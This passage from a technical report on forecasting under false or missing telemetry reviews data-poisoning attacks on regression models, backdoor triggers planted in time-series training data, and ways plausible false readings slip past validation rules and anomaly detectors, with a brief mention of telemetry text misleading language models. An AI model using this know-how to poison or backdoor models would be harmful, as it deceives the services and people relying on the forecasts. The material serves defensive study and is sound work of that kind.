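Another model used only the real positions, without filling the gaps. Its error was about 1.5 times that of Chang and Kim's model on the original data, and 2.5 to 3.3 times in a stress test with 71% of positions missing. Leaving gaps unfilled avoids false positions, but the model can have too little information when few real positions remain.

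These tests compare models, but they do not show how much the gaps add to the error. Chang and Kim built a separate data set for the stress test and warn against comparing its errors directly with the others. They also filled the gaps before dividing the tracks into past and future. The straight-line method could therefore use a position the model was meant to predict to fill a gap just before the forecast, which would make the errors too low. In *Trustworthy Geospatial AI Workflows*, Acharya, Roehr and Gotlieb (2026) collected 30 million AIS records from a single day but left the link between reporting gaps and forecast errors to future work.

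Missing values can also be mistaken for real ones. In *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues (2025) found records of tankers in the Baltic Sea that were listed as both moored and moving at 102 knots. They treat these records as anomalies, but the speeds were probably missing. Chang and Kim point out that 102.3 knots is the AIS code for "speed not available".

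A few such codes can distort an average. The median speed of the moored tankers was zero in every year, but the mean in 2012 was 0.17 knots. If all the other records had been zero, 17 codes in 10,000 records would have produced that mean.

### TS-Fault and pretrained models

Missing readings often occur together with false ones, and the TS-Fault benchmark by Zhao and colleagues tests such combinations. It covers four types of fault. In its tests, one fault raised TimesFM's squared error by about 87,000%.

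| Fault type | What happens to the input | Median rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or brief shift appears with distorted timing | 3.7% |
| Dependency fracture | Series that normally move together respond at the wrong time, by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction | 0.1% |
| Regime change with missing readings | Trend, level and cycles change while blocks of readings disappear | About 18,000% |
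| Cascading failure | A sensor drifts, sticks or hits its limit, and the error spreads to related series, which then lose readings | About 1,400% |

Each test gives a model 336 past readings, from which it forecasts the next 96. The benchmark applies the fault at one of five severity levels, places it where it is likely to affect the forecast most, and compares the forecast with the values that actually followed. The 21 models include simple statistical methods, neural networks trained on each data set, and three pretrained foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) used without further training.

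Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust to faults (rank correlation −0.54), but this pattern depended on the type of fault. Under the first two types, the models ranked almost the same as on clean data. Under the other two, the clean-data ranking barely predicted which model would do best, and these two types produced all 884 cases in which the squared error grew at least tenfold.

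The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the largest average errors under faults and the largest increases relative to their errors on clean data. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second by squared error, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, although Zhao and colleagues describe all three as the most accurate. The ranking under faults also depends on the measure. By the median increase in error over all tests, iTransformer, which is not pretrained, came last, and Moirai was 10th.

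Zhao and colleagues blame these failures on learned patterns, including smooth changes, regular cycles and series that move together. They add that the pretrained models could not recover because the models had not adapted to the data at hand. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and do not test it separately.

The results for simple methods suggest that it is not the whole explanation. A forecast that repeats the last reading uses no learned patterns, yet its average squared error under faults was 130, not far below the pretrained models' 153 to 166, while the LSTM's was 0.78. Much of the failure may therefore come from following the latest readings too closely. A standard LSTM also keeps its running summary of past readings within fixed limits, so even a huge false reading has a limited effect on its forecast.

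The forecast that repeats the last reading also shows the size of the faults behind the very large percentages, because its error is the difference between that reading and the true future value. Its squared error was 1.2 on clean data, 12 at the mildest fault level and 284 at the most severe. If the benchmark measures values in standard deviations, as is usual for these data sets, the last reading was typically wrong by about 3.5 standard deviations at the mildest level and 17 at the most severe. These figures average all four fault types, and the first two barely affected this forecast, so the errors under the other two must have been larger.

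For a courier service whose daily orders have a standard deviation of 12, those are errors of about 40 and 200 orders. Errors that large happen, for instance, when a system records orders twice or writes zeros during an outage. A frozen sensor usually repeats an ordinary value, so its error would seldom reach even the mildest level.

The percentages also depend heavily on how small the error was before the fault. On the electricity data, faults multiplied TimesFM's squared error by 2,090 and that of repeating the last reading by 85. But the squared errors under faults were 214 for TimesFM and 171 for repeating the last reading, so TimesFM's typical error was only about 12% larger.

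The benchmark gives no separate figure for missing readings, because both fault types that remove readings also falsify others. Zhao and colleagues modelled the faults on documented failures but did not take them from incident records. They leave large-scale tests on real faults to future work.

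## What happens when false readings are used for retraining?

A false reading in the training data can make forecasts wrong for weeks or years after the source of the error is gone. The service stores the reading, fits the model to it, and then applies the fitted parameters to new, true readings. The damage is usually small if the reading is one of many similar ones, but it can be large if the reading describes a rare condition such as a holiday. Robust fitting methods work well against false values that stand out, but much less well against those that agree with one another or lie close to the true values.

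### How long the error lasts

Suppose again that the courier service records 400 orders on a Tuesday instead of 300. The model stops using the false count as a lag feature after a week, but the count stays in the 60-day training set. The service retrains every Sunday night, so eight successive models are trained on the false count, and the last of them stays in use until 61 days after the error. If the model includes a usual level for each weekday, one count of 400 among eight Tuesdays raises the Tuesday level from 300 to 312.5.

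If someone finds the mistake and corrects the stored count, the next retraining removes the error, because the service fits its model from scratch every Sunday. Correcting the record is not enough when a model is updated continuously, because the software adjusts the existing parameters slightly after each new reading, and the false count has already changed them.

The table compares three ways of estimating the usual number of daily orders after one count is 100 too high. The service recalculates each estimate every day.

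| Method | Error at once | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 60 days (sliding window) | 1.7 orders | 1.7 | 0 |
| Average of all days on record, starting with 60 | 1.7 orders | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Continuous updating, with a 10% weight on the newest count | 10 orders | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Continuous updating reacts most strongly to a short falsification, but it also recovers fastest. If each daily count is 100 orders too high for a week, the continuously updated estimate is 52 orders too high at the end of that week, while the sliding-window estimate is 12 too high. An average of all days always retains some of the error.

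### Holidays and other rare conditions

Holidays have the same weakness as quiet streets, because there are few genuine readings to offset a false one. Raising the counts on 5% of ordinary days by 20% takes about 18 false counts a year and raises the mean by only 1%. With only three holidays on record, a single count that is 60% too high raises the holiday mean by 20%. A 60-day window often contains no holiday, so a service that forecasts New Year's Eve has to keep older records. If it uses the last three New Year's Eves, one false count will distort the forecast for three years.

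This kind of error barely changes the usual accuracy figures. A forecast that is 20% too high on one day adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the year's average error.

An experiment on road traffic data gives some indirect support. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted the moments in a data set by the forecast error of a model trained on clean data. They then planted the same false pattern in one group of moments at a time and trained a new model on each altered data set. The new models reproduced the pattern most closely where the clean model had been least accurate. Holidays and storms are usually both rare and hard to forecast, though not all hard-to-forecast moments are rare.

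### The attacker chooses and the model refits

Finding the most harmful training data is harder than finding the most harmful input to a finished model, because the model changes with the data. Researchers write the search as a two-level problem:

maximise error(θ(P)) over P, where θ(P) minimises loss(genuine data + P)

P is the set of false points, and θ(P) denotes the model's parameters after training on the genuine and false points together. The learner fits the model as usual on the inner level, while the attacker on the outer level chooses the false points that maximize the fitted model's error on clean data. The attacker's search has to account for how the fit changes whenever a point moves.

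Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem for linear regression. They added false records to data on drug doses, loans and house prices, so that 4% to 20% of each training set was false. They kept every false value within the range of the data. In the worst case, the squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model, so the typical error was about 12 times as large. With 20% false records, one model's recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. The attacker did not need the real training data, since false records designed with a substitute data set were usually about as harmful.

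These data sets contain no telemetry, and few outsiders could supply a fifth of a delivery platform's training data. But Jagielski and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as more models update regularly on incoming data, because someone who controls a few devices can submit false measurements that the models train on directly.

### Leaving out the worst-fitting points

The defence in the same paper, TRIM, fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest residuals, and refits on those. It repeats this until the selection stops changing. For example, if five Fridays have 290, 300, 310, 300 and 500 orders, the mean is 340 and the count of 500 is furthest from it. Without that count, the mean is 300.

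In most of the paper's experiments, TRIM kept the squared error within 1% of the clean model's. For ordinary linear regression with up to 20% false points, a theorem limits the squared error to roughly 1.25 times the clean value. This guarantee assumes that TRIM finds the best selection of points, which it does not always do.

Anyone using TRIM has to specify how many points to leave out. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that the original tests of TRIM used the true share of false points, which a real defender does not know. When they tried other values, the model became less accurate both when the guess was too low, which left false points in the data, and when it was too high, which removed genuine ones. Their version, iTrim, searches for the right share.

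The genuine points that trimming removes may be the ones the service needs most. Suppose the courier service's 60 days include three real storm days with 450 orders each, while the other days have about 300. Trimming 5% of the data removes those three days and leaves the model with no storm data to train on.

The two studies got different results for the Huber loss, which Uber and Google Maps have used in training. In one of the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, Huber regression had 3.28 times the squared error of a model with no defence. When Müller and colleagues added 2% false records to the warfarin data, the median error of seven models rose by 29%, but that of Huber regression rose by less than 1%. The results probably differ because the studies used different attacks. Müller and colleagues kept the patients' details and gave them extreme false doses, which produces large residuals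 that the Huber loss gives less weight than squared error would. Jagielski and colleagues optimised the details as well, and a point with unusual details can pull the fitted line towards itself until its residual is small.

### Corrupted electricity records

Research on electricity demand has mostly used random falsification, which is cruder but makes larger changes. In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) multiplied randomly chosen values in a demand record by random factors, then forecast the following year with four kinds of model. Support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance, was the most robust, closely followed by linear regression. All four models failed when the falsification was large. In a blog post of the same title, Hong (2017) called the paper the first in the load-forecasting literature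 to formally address cybersecurity. A similar benchmark for wind power, *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting*, tested six models, and none was accurate when the data was very strongly falsified.

*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) presented three remedies, including two that refit repeatedly and give less weight to hours with large residuals. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared several of these methods with a new one in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*. They altered a random share of the hours in two years of hourly demand, trained the models on that data, and tested them on an unaltered third year. The table gives the average percentage error when the altered hours were 50% too high on average.

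| Share of hours altered | Linear regression | L1 regression | Weighted support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 27.4% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 37.2% | 31.2% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 42.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% |

Linear regression learns roughly the average of the true and false data. If the readings are 50% too high in 40% of the hours, the average is 20% too high, which is close to the 17.4% error. L1 regression minimises the total absolute error, so it behaves like a median and stays accurate until about half of the hours are false. The weighted model starts from an L1 fit and gives each hour a weight that shrinks quickly as its residual becomes unusual.

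The weighted model can stay accurate when most values are false only because the false values are scattered. The increases in the table have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so the true values still form the tightest group. When Luo and colleagues halved the spread and altered 70% of the hours, the weighted model's error rose from 9.6% to 28.3%, close to linear regression's 32.4%. False values that agree with one another, such as readings all scaled by an accidental change of units, are therefore much more dangerous.

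Random selection also makes the test easier because it leaves some genuine readings for every hour, weekday and season. A fault that lasts all summer could leave no genuine summer readings in a year's data.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025) presents a newer method that adds a separate correction to the model for each reading, with a penalty that roughly counts the corrections used. Readings with small residuals get no correction, while those with large residuals get one that absorbs most of the residual. If the threshold is 10 orders, a count that is off by 100 orders has a residual of one order after correction, and a count that is off by 20 has a residual of five. A count that is off by nine is not corrected, so small falsifications still affect the fit.

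On clean demand data from New England, the method was as accurate as ordinary regression, with an average error of 4.1%. Song and Wang also altered up to 80% of the training values and report that the method was much more robust than ordinary regression. The paper is an unfinished draft that shows these results only in graphs, so the tables of Luo and colleagues remain more useful evidence. Its simulations also give designers a reason for caution, because robust methods tend to tolerate a smaller share of false readings when a model has more features, and the demand model in this study has 285.

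*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of research on power grids, describes work by Liang and colleagues that altered the demand values, the temperatures or both in the training data. All three changes made the forecasts worse, even with detectors in place. The review also covers federated learning, in which customers' devices train a shared model without handing over their data. One corrupted device has less influence on such a model, but an attacker has more places to interfere.

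### Small changes to traffic data

The poisoning model by Wang and colleagues makes small, optimised changes to traffic data. They applied it to the queue estimate at a traffic light and to a classifier that tells cars from lorries by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. The original classifier relied mainly on acceleration. After slight changes to six data points, the classifier gave both features equal weight, as the researchers intended.

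False readings affect the classifier for longer than the queue model. The queue model fits a new line in every traffic light cycle, so false arrivals affect only the current estimate. The classifier learns from stored data, and its error remains until someone retrains it on better data.

Wang and colleagues tried three robust methods, Huber regression, TRIM and RANSAC, on the falsified queue data, but none corrected the estimate. The altered points probably stayed so close to the fitted line that they left no large residuals to trim. The queue model also limits the slope of its line to physically reasonable values. Once the slope reached its limit, the attack slowed but still worked, because it could shift the whole line instead of tilting it. Limits on fitted parameters are easy to add and seem worth having, but they cap only part of the error.

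### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a planted association between a short input pattern, called the trigger, and a forecast chosen by the attacker. The model forecasts normally until the trigger appears. Lin and colleagues introduced backdoors to forecasting with many variables. In their main experiment, the trigger lasted four time steps and the planted pattern that followed lasted seven. They inserted both at 3% of the time points and in 30% of the variables. A model trained on this data learns that the pattern follows the trigger in the same way it learns real patterns, such as the evening rush following the afternoon.

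On one set of road traffic data, the attack halved the average distance between the models' forecasts and the planted pattern, from 35.6 to 17.5. The error on clean inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. On three of the other four data sets, this error fell or did not rise noticeably. Even a randomly shaped trigger reduced the distance to 22.0, so much of the effect came from repeating a sequence in the training data. In principle, an accident could do the same. If a faulty gateway sends zeros just before it delivers a backlog of orders, and does so often enough, a model may learn to forecast a surge after every run of zeros.

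The original attack targeted forecasts of 12 steps. Its successor TDBA also lets the attacker choose where in the forecast the pattern appears. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors to 720 steps and still worked with 1% of the training samples poisoned. It changed the error on clean data by less than 1% on average. But it assumes the victim outsources training to a platform the attacker controls, which gives the attacker much more access than the ability to falsify some readings. Both methods also require the attacker to insert the trigger into the live data later.

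Only one of the defences that Xiang and colleagues tested, further training on half of the original training data, removed the backdoor almost completely. A service could also remove a backdoor that exists only in the old parameters by retraining from scratch on its own clean records. But if the stored records contain the triggers, every retraining reintroduces the backdoor until those records leave the training window.

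### When the forecast changes the next data

A forecast can influence the readings later used to check it. Suppose true demand is 300 orders a day, but a false reading has lowered a courier service's forecast to 240. The manager schedules couriers for 240 orders, the app stops accepting orders when all the couriers are busy, and the service records 240. If the next forecast equals the last recorded count, it will be 240 again. The error can then last indefinitely, even though every later reading correctly counts the orders accepted.

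The manager can break the loop by always scheduling enough couriers for 10% more orders than forecast. The service then records 264 orders on the first day, 290 on the second and 300 on the third. A forecast that is too high usually corrects itself at once, because extra couriers do not increase the number of orders. The error could persist if the manager cut prices to keep the couriers busy and the lower prices attracted more customers.

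Electricity demand has similar loops. In the simulated power system of Chen, Tan and Zhang, forecasts that were too low forced the operator to cut off customers. The meters would then record the electricity delivered, which is less than customers wanted, and a model trained on those readings would underestimate demand. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how a falsified demand forecast can lead operators to choose a restoration plan that fails under the real load. The longer outage would also appear as low demand in the record. Prices can have the opposite effect. If a forecast that is too high raises the price and customers respond by using less, the next readings will exaggerate the forecast's error.

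A false report of a traffic jam also partly sustains itself, because diverted drivers no longer send readings from that road that could correct the error. If the service stores the distorted travel times for training, the error also enters the road's historical data. These feedback loops follow from how the systems work, but the size of their effects in practice is uncertain. For example, Wang and colleagues simulated the extra delay that a false queue estimate causes at a junction, but did not retrain a model on the resulting traffic.

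### Checks before a new model goes into use

One safeguard is to test each new model on readings that engineers have verified and that ordinary telemetry cannot overwrite. Luo and colleagues could see the damage in their experiments because they left the test year untouched. If they had falsified it in the same way as the training years, a model that had learned the false level would have scored well. A defence called RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) has this weakness. It leaves out training points that make the model worse on a validation sample, but Jagielski and colleagues note that this sample may itself contain outliers.

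A protected test set can still miss errors in conditions it barely covers, so engineers need to score the model separately on holidays, storms and quiet districts, with enough verified examples of each. They also have to update the set as demand changes, and each update can let in false readings. A model with a backdoor still passes the test, because clean readings do not contain the trigger that activates it.

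Another safeguard is to keep new readings out of the training data for a while, so that staff have time to discover faults. At Charles de Gaulle airport, 13 days passed between the thermometer's first suspicious jump and Polymarket's switch to another station. A two-week delay would have kept that jump out of a model's training data until the switch, but a one-week delay would not. A delay also makes the model learn about real changes later. Uber's travel-time forecasts drifted within days of each weekly retraining, so a long delay would suit them badly. It would do less harm to forecasts of slow-changing quantities, such as a restaurant's usual preparation time.

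Engineers can also run the new and previous models on the same inputs and examine the largest differences. If the forecast for New Year's Eve has risen by 20% since last week, they can look up which records caused the change. The comparison doesn't show whether a change is real, and it can miss a gradual one. If poisoned data raises the forecast by 2% a week and the alarm is set at 5%, the forecast will be 17% too high after eight weeks without triggering an alarm. Also comparing each new model with one from several months ago would reveal the accumulated change, although by then some of it may reflect real growth.

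## What can input validation catch, and what gets through?

Input validation can catch readings that are malformed, impossible or too old, and unusually small or large batches of data. It lets through most false readings that are plausible. Validation applies fixed rules to data before it reaches the model. If a reading or batch breaks a rule, the software can reject it, hold it for a person to check, or let it through with a warning. Most of these rules need only the latest data and a limit set in advance, unlike statistical detectors, which follow a series over time.

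### One false speed, rule by rule

Suppose 20 couriers' phones are moving along a street at about 30 km/h. Another phone, also moving at 30 km/h, falsely reports 3 km/h at 18:02. The table applies each kind of rule to this reading, with limits the courier service might choose.

| Rule | Example of a limit | Result for the false 3 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Format and units | A number, in km/h, from a registered phone | Passes |
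| Permitted range | 0 to 130 km/h | Passes |
| Rate of change | At most 60 km/h in four seconds | Passes, because the phone seems to have slowed by 27 km/h |
| Physical consistency | Speed agrees with the distance between positions | Passes if the positions are false too |
| Freshness | At most two minutes old | Passes |
| Record count | Close to the usual number for that hour | Passes, because one reading barely changes the count |
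| Batch distribution | Similar mix of speeds to last month's | Passes, because only one reading in 21 is slow |
| Comparison with other vehicles | At least a third of the median speed | Fails, because the median is 30 km/h |

Only the comparison with other vehicles flags the false speed, and it does not prove the speed is false, because a courier looking for a house number may really be moving at 3 km/h. On a side street at night, there may be no other phone to compare with.

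Format rules cannot detect a false value that is in an allowed format. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018), which describes Amazon's validation system Deequ, separates syntactic accuracy from semantic accuracy. If a shop lists a red product as blue, the entry is syntactically accurate, because blue is an allowed colour, but semantically wrong. The false 3 km/h is the same kind of error, as is a speed in metres per second labelled as km/h. Format rules matter more for free text. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) reports that text fields in telemetry can mislead language models that read them, so these fields need strict formats.

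A tighter range, such as a minimum of 10 km/h, would catch the false speed, but it would also reject the genuine low readings from a traffic jam, so the service's forecasts would miss the jam. Range rules work best against impossible values, such as a negative speed or a speed of 102 knots for a moored tanker.

Physical consistency rules compare values that depend on each other. At 30 km/h a phone moves about 33 metres in four seconds, and at 3 km/h it moves about 3 metres. If the speed is false but the positions are true, the two don't match and the reading fails the check. Someone who invents the whole track can easily pass the check by making the speeds and positions match.

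### Rules for whole batches

Record counts reveal outages and duplicates that no check on a single reading would find. In an example by Schelter and colleagues, Deequ issues a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the previous mean, and an error when it is more than four away. If the courier service normally receives 300 orders a day with a standard deviation of 12, the warning limits are 264 and 336, and the error limits are 252 and 348. A count of 400 or zero would cause an error. A false count of 330 on a day with 300 orders would pass, but it would raise the next day's forecast by 18 orders if that forecast gives the latest count a weight of 0.6.

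To compare the distribution of a batch with a reference, engineers often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the reference data into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of readings, and count how the new readings fall into the same bins. If q is a bin's share of the reference and p its share of the new batch, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A common alarm limit for the population stability index (PSI) is 0.2. Suppose crossing times are sorted into ten bins that normally hold 10% of the readings each. One reading in six is false and lands in the slowest bin, while the genuine readings are spread as usual. The slowest bin's share rises to 25%, and each of the others falls to 8.3%. The PSI is then 0.16, so the batch passes. But if the genuine readings average two minutes and the false ones 20, the recorded average rises from two minutes to five.

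A small batch can also exceed the limit by chance. With 50 readings in ten bins, each bin would hold five on average, but counts of three or seven are common. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records, it gave an alarm on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two. The numbers will differ for telemetry, but a service that checks quiet streets every five minutes would often have fewer than 50 readings per street.

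A low false-alarm rate is not enough either. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method in the same test, hardly ever gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the changes Singh later made to the data.

### Validation at Google, Amazon and Meta

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system, which checks records against a schema that lists the expected fields with their types and loose limits. The system can also compare distributions. Both Google's system and Deequ can use a sample of data to suggest rules for engineers to inspect and approve.

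Human review of the suggested rules is important. *Auto-Validate* (2021) tested the rules on production data without it, and Google's tool gave false alarms on more than 90% of the text columns, and Deequ on more than 20%. The cause was often a rule that allowed only values already in the sample, so a new date counted as an error. Numerical readings such as speeds may cause fewer of these false alarms, but the test did not cover them.

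Schelter and colleagues found similar errors on a smaller scale. They let Deequ suggest rules from 10% of a set of Twitter user records and applied them to the rest. One rule allowed only the ten languages in the sample and so rejected rare ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. Another required every user to have a different number of posts, which was true of only 64% of the values. Most of the other rules held. The test measured whether the rules accepted genuine data, not how much falsified data they would have caught.

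*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that schema checks and similar rules at Meta did not reliably single out the faults that harmed its models. Engineers also received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%, but there were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

One difficulty was that older methods compared each day with the day before, or with all past data combined. A Saturday then looks abnormal beside a Friday, and a shopping day such as Black Friday looks like a fault. Shankar and colleagues instead store a separate summary of each day's data, known as a partition summary. Their system GATE calculates six statistics for every feature, including the mean and the share of values present, and converts each into a z-score:

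z = (today's value − mean of the last seven days) / standard deviation of the last seven days

If a feature is normally 98% complete with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a day with 95% has a z-score of −6. GATE then averages the absolute values of these scores over groups of features that usually change together. It raises an alert if the day's averages are far from those of even the most similar earlier days. In one case, engineers had spent several days trying to explain a drop in a model's performance. The most abnormal group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

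The team tested GATE on two of Instagram's models, each with at least 20,000 features. They set the alert threshold to catch 90% of the failures and measured precision, the share of alerts that were right. On average, GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first data set and 1.3 times on the second. The smaller gain is unsurprising because between 44% and 59% of the days in the second set were failures, so an alert every day would have been right about half the time. Each set covered only about a month, and the first contained roughly five to ten failures.

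These results also depend on what counts as a failure. A day counted as one only if the model's errors, its calibration or the number of clicks worsened by a set amount. By that standard, an alert about a few false values is a false alarm. Shankar and colleagues rejected one popular statistical test partly because it could react strongly when only 1% of the records were wrong. That makes sense for a model that recommends videos, but a delivery service might want to know about the 1% if they all concerned one restaurant. Averaging over groups of features can also hide faults, since a fault in one feature barely changes the average of a hundred.

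### What other teams check

Even simple range and freshness checks do not seem to be universal. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, mostly in banking and online retail. Participants in six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, and those in five tracked missing values in the live inputs. Permitted ranges for features came up in two groups, as did counts and missing values in source tables. The age of stored features came up in only one. Seven groups are too few to show how common each check is elsewhere.

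Newer designs apply the rules earlier and to smaller batches. *Stream DaQ* (2025) adapts checks from seven tools for stored data to run on short time windows of a continuous stream. This would suit a courier service, which cannot wait for a daily summary before it forecasts the next delivery. But each window holds fewer readings, so chance variation causes more alarms.

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for sales forecasting, checks freshness, completeness and units before the true sales figures are known. It calculates forecast errors only once those figures are complete. If half of Tuesday's orders have not yet reached the database, a forecast that is far too low can look accurate.

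### How weather services check readings

Weather services have checked incoming readings for much longer than machine-learning teams have, and they can compare each reading with a physical forecast. They usually start with a gross-error check, which removes impossible or nearly impossible values, such as 60 °C in Paris.

The next comparison uses a short forecast made before the reading arrived. A reading passes if

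|reading − forecast| ≤ k × √(σᵣ² + σₓ²)

where σᵣ is the typical error of the instrument, σₓ is the typical error of the forecast, and k is a multiple that the service chooses. If a thermometer is typically wrong by 0.5 °C and the forecast by 1.5 °C, the square root is about 1.6 °C. With k = 4, the service accepts anything within 6.3 °C of the forecast. Errors as small as those in the GenCast attack, about 7% of the ordinary forecast error, would pass easily.

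Comparison with neighbouring stations can catch smaller errors. The service estimates the value at one station from those around it, allowing for differences such as height, and flags a reading that is too far from the estimate. The temperature jumps at Charles de Gaulle airport would probably have failed this check, since no other station in the area recorded them. But the check works only if the neighbouring readings are accurate. When GPS jamming affects every aircraft in a region, their false wind readings may agree with one another and pass.

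Only a limited number of checks are possible on aircraft data before transmission, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Aircraft-Based Observations Data Monitoring*. Monitoring centres therefore also compare the data with forecasts and publish monthly reports. A monthly comparison can identify an aircraft with a persistent fault, but many forecasts may have used its readings by then.

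### What the European aircraft-data centre rejects

The European Meteorological Aircraft Derived Data Centre (EMADDC) calculates winds and temperatures from Mode-S messages. De Haan, de Jong and colleagues (2025) report in *EMADDC* that the centre processes about 75 million aircraft observations a day and releases over 55 million wind and 32 million temperature values.

Most of the readings that fail the centre's input checks are probably correct. The most common reason for rejection, at 16% of readings, is a roll angle above 2.5 degrees, which means the aircraft is turning. The wind formula assumes the wings are nearly level, so a correct reading from a turning aircraft can produce a wrong wind estimate. Another 2% of readings have a Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) of zero, which the temperature formula cannot use because it divides by the Mach number. Impossible or very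 unlikely values are rarer. About 1% of readings have an airspeed outside 100 to 570 knots, and fewer than 1% have inconsistent positions.

Later checks remove duplicates and single values that depart from a straight line through an aircraft's last 30 seconds of data. The centre also keeps a list of approved aircraft. It compares each aircraft's winds over 14 days with ECMWF forecasts and excludes the aircraft if the standard deviation of the differences exceeds 4 knots. For temperature, the limit is 1.23 °C.

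The centre compares observations with forecasts at least nine hours old, so that it doesn't check them against a forecast that already includes them. Otherwise a false wind report could shift the forecast towards the false value, and the next false report from the same aircraft would then seem to agree with the forecast.

In the first three months of 2024, the centre calculated 4.4 billion winds, which differed from the forecast with a standard deviation of 4.8 metres per second. After it removed duplicates and aircraft that were not on the safe list, 2.9 billion winds remained, and the standard deviation fell to 2.5 metres per second. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the list selects aircraft that agree with forecasts. Weather balloons provide a more independent test, and in early 2023 de Haan and colleagues found that the winds generally agreed slightly better with the balloons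 than with the forecast.

The safe list is based on each aircraft's record, so it can miss a brief fault. Suppose an aircraft's reported winds normally differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 knots, but GPS interference makes 1% of them wrong by 20 knots. The standard deviation rises only to √(9 + 0.01 × 400), or about 3.6 knots, and the aircraft stays on the list. If the false winds change smoothly for several minutes, they may also pass the 30-second check.

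### When the extreme reading is true

Any rule that rejects unusual values will sometimes reject true ones. Suppose a model forecasts a wind of 15 metres per second, but a storm develops faster than expected and a station measures 35. If the service rejects readings that differ from the forecast by more than 12, it rejects the reading that would have corrected the forecast. This failure is most likely when the forecast is badly wrong, which is when true readings are most valuable.

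If three neighbouring stations also report winds above 30 metres per second, the storm is probably real, and the service can accept all four readings despite the forecast. A violent local gust that hits only one station is still hard to tell from a broken instrument. Holding a doubtful reading is therefore safer than deleting it, because later readings may confirm it.

The courier service has the same problem with its order counts. With the limits of 252 and 348, a real storm day with 450 orders would cause an error. If that error stops the data from entering the model, the next day's forecast will not account for the surge. Limits wide enough to accept the storm day would also accept the false count of 400. A separate limit for days with storm warnings would help, as would checking the count against another record, such as the number of payments, which should match the number of orders.

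### Thresholds and alert fatigue

A limit that seems strict for one feature can cause many false alarms when applied to thousands. If a feature follows a normal distribution, about 0.27% of its genuine values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Checking 20,000 such features once a day would therefore produce about 54 false alarms daily. Real features often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the number could be higher. Related features also tend to trigger alarms together, which is why GATE groups them.

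Because real faults are rare, even a fairly accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one batch in 100 is corrupt, and a rule flags 90% of corrupt batches and 5% of good ones. Among 10,000 batches, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. Engineers who find nothing wrong after about five in six alerts may stop checking them, as they did at Meta. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, lists this alert fatigue among 19 challenges and attributes it to misconfigured thresholds.

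Testing the limits before use is difficult. Practitioners in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) run automated checks on data quality, with limits on missing values, but say that artificial test data cannot reproduce the scale and distributions of real data. A courier service could instead run a new rule silently on several months of stored readings, including a holiday and a storm. It would count the alarms on days known to be normal, then add false readings of different sizes to see which ones the rule catches.

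No single limit suits every forecast. *Phorecaster365* recommends choosing limits based on how much the data normally varies, how late it arrives and how serious a failure would be. It also reports alerts by segment, so users can see which part of the data has a problem. The courier service could set a loose limit for a busy street, where one false reading hardly matters, and manually check every unusual holiday count, because a single false count can distort the forecast for years.

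## Can anomaly detection tell a plausible false reading from a real change?

Anomaly detection alone can rarely tell a plausible false reading from a real change. It can show that readings differ from a model's prediction, but a false traffic jam and a real one can differ from it by the same amount. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether deliveries on that road are late. Detectors are still useful because a well-chosen one limits the size of errors that can persist without triggering an alarm.

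### Residuals and thresholds

A residual-based detector predicts the next reading and raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the prediction and the reading that arrives, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the courier service averages the crossing times on a road segment every five minutes, and its detector expects an average of two minutes and allows a residual of up to three. An average of six minutes has a residual of four and raises an alarm, but an average of four minutes has a residual of two and passes, even if the same error continues all evening.

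Engineers usually choose the threshold from the residuals of ordinary data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026), for example, uses the 95th percentile of the scores in its training data. This works for comparing detectors, but about 5% of ordinary readings exceed such a threshold by design. A service with a million readings a day would get about 50,000 false alarms a day.

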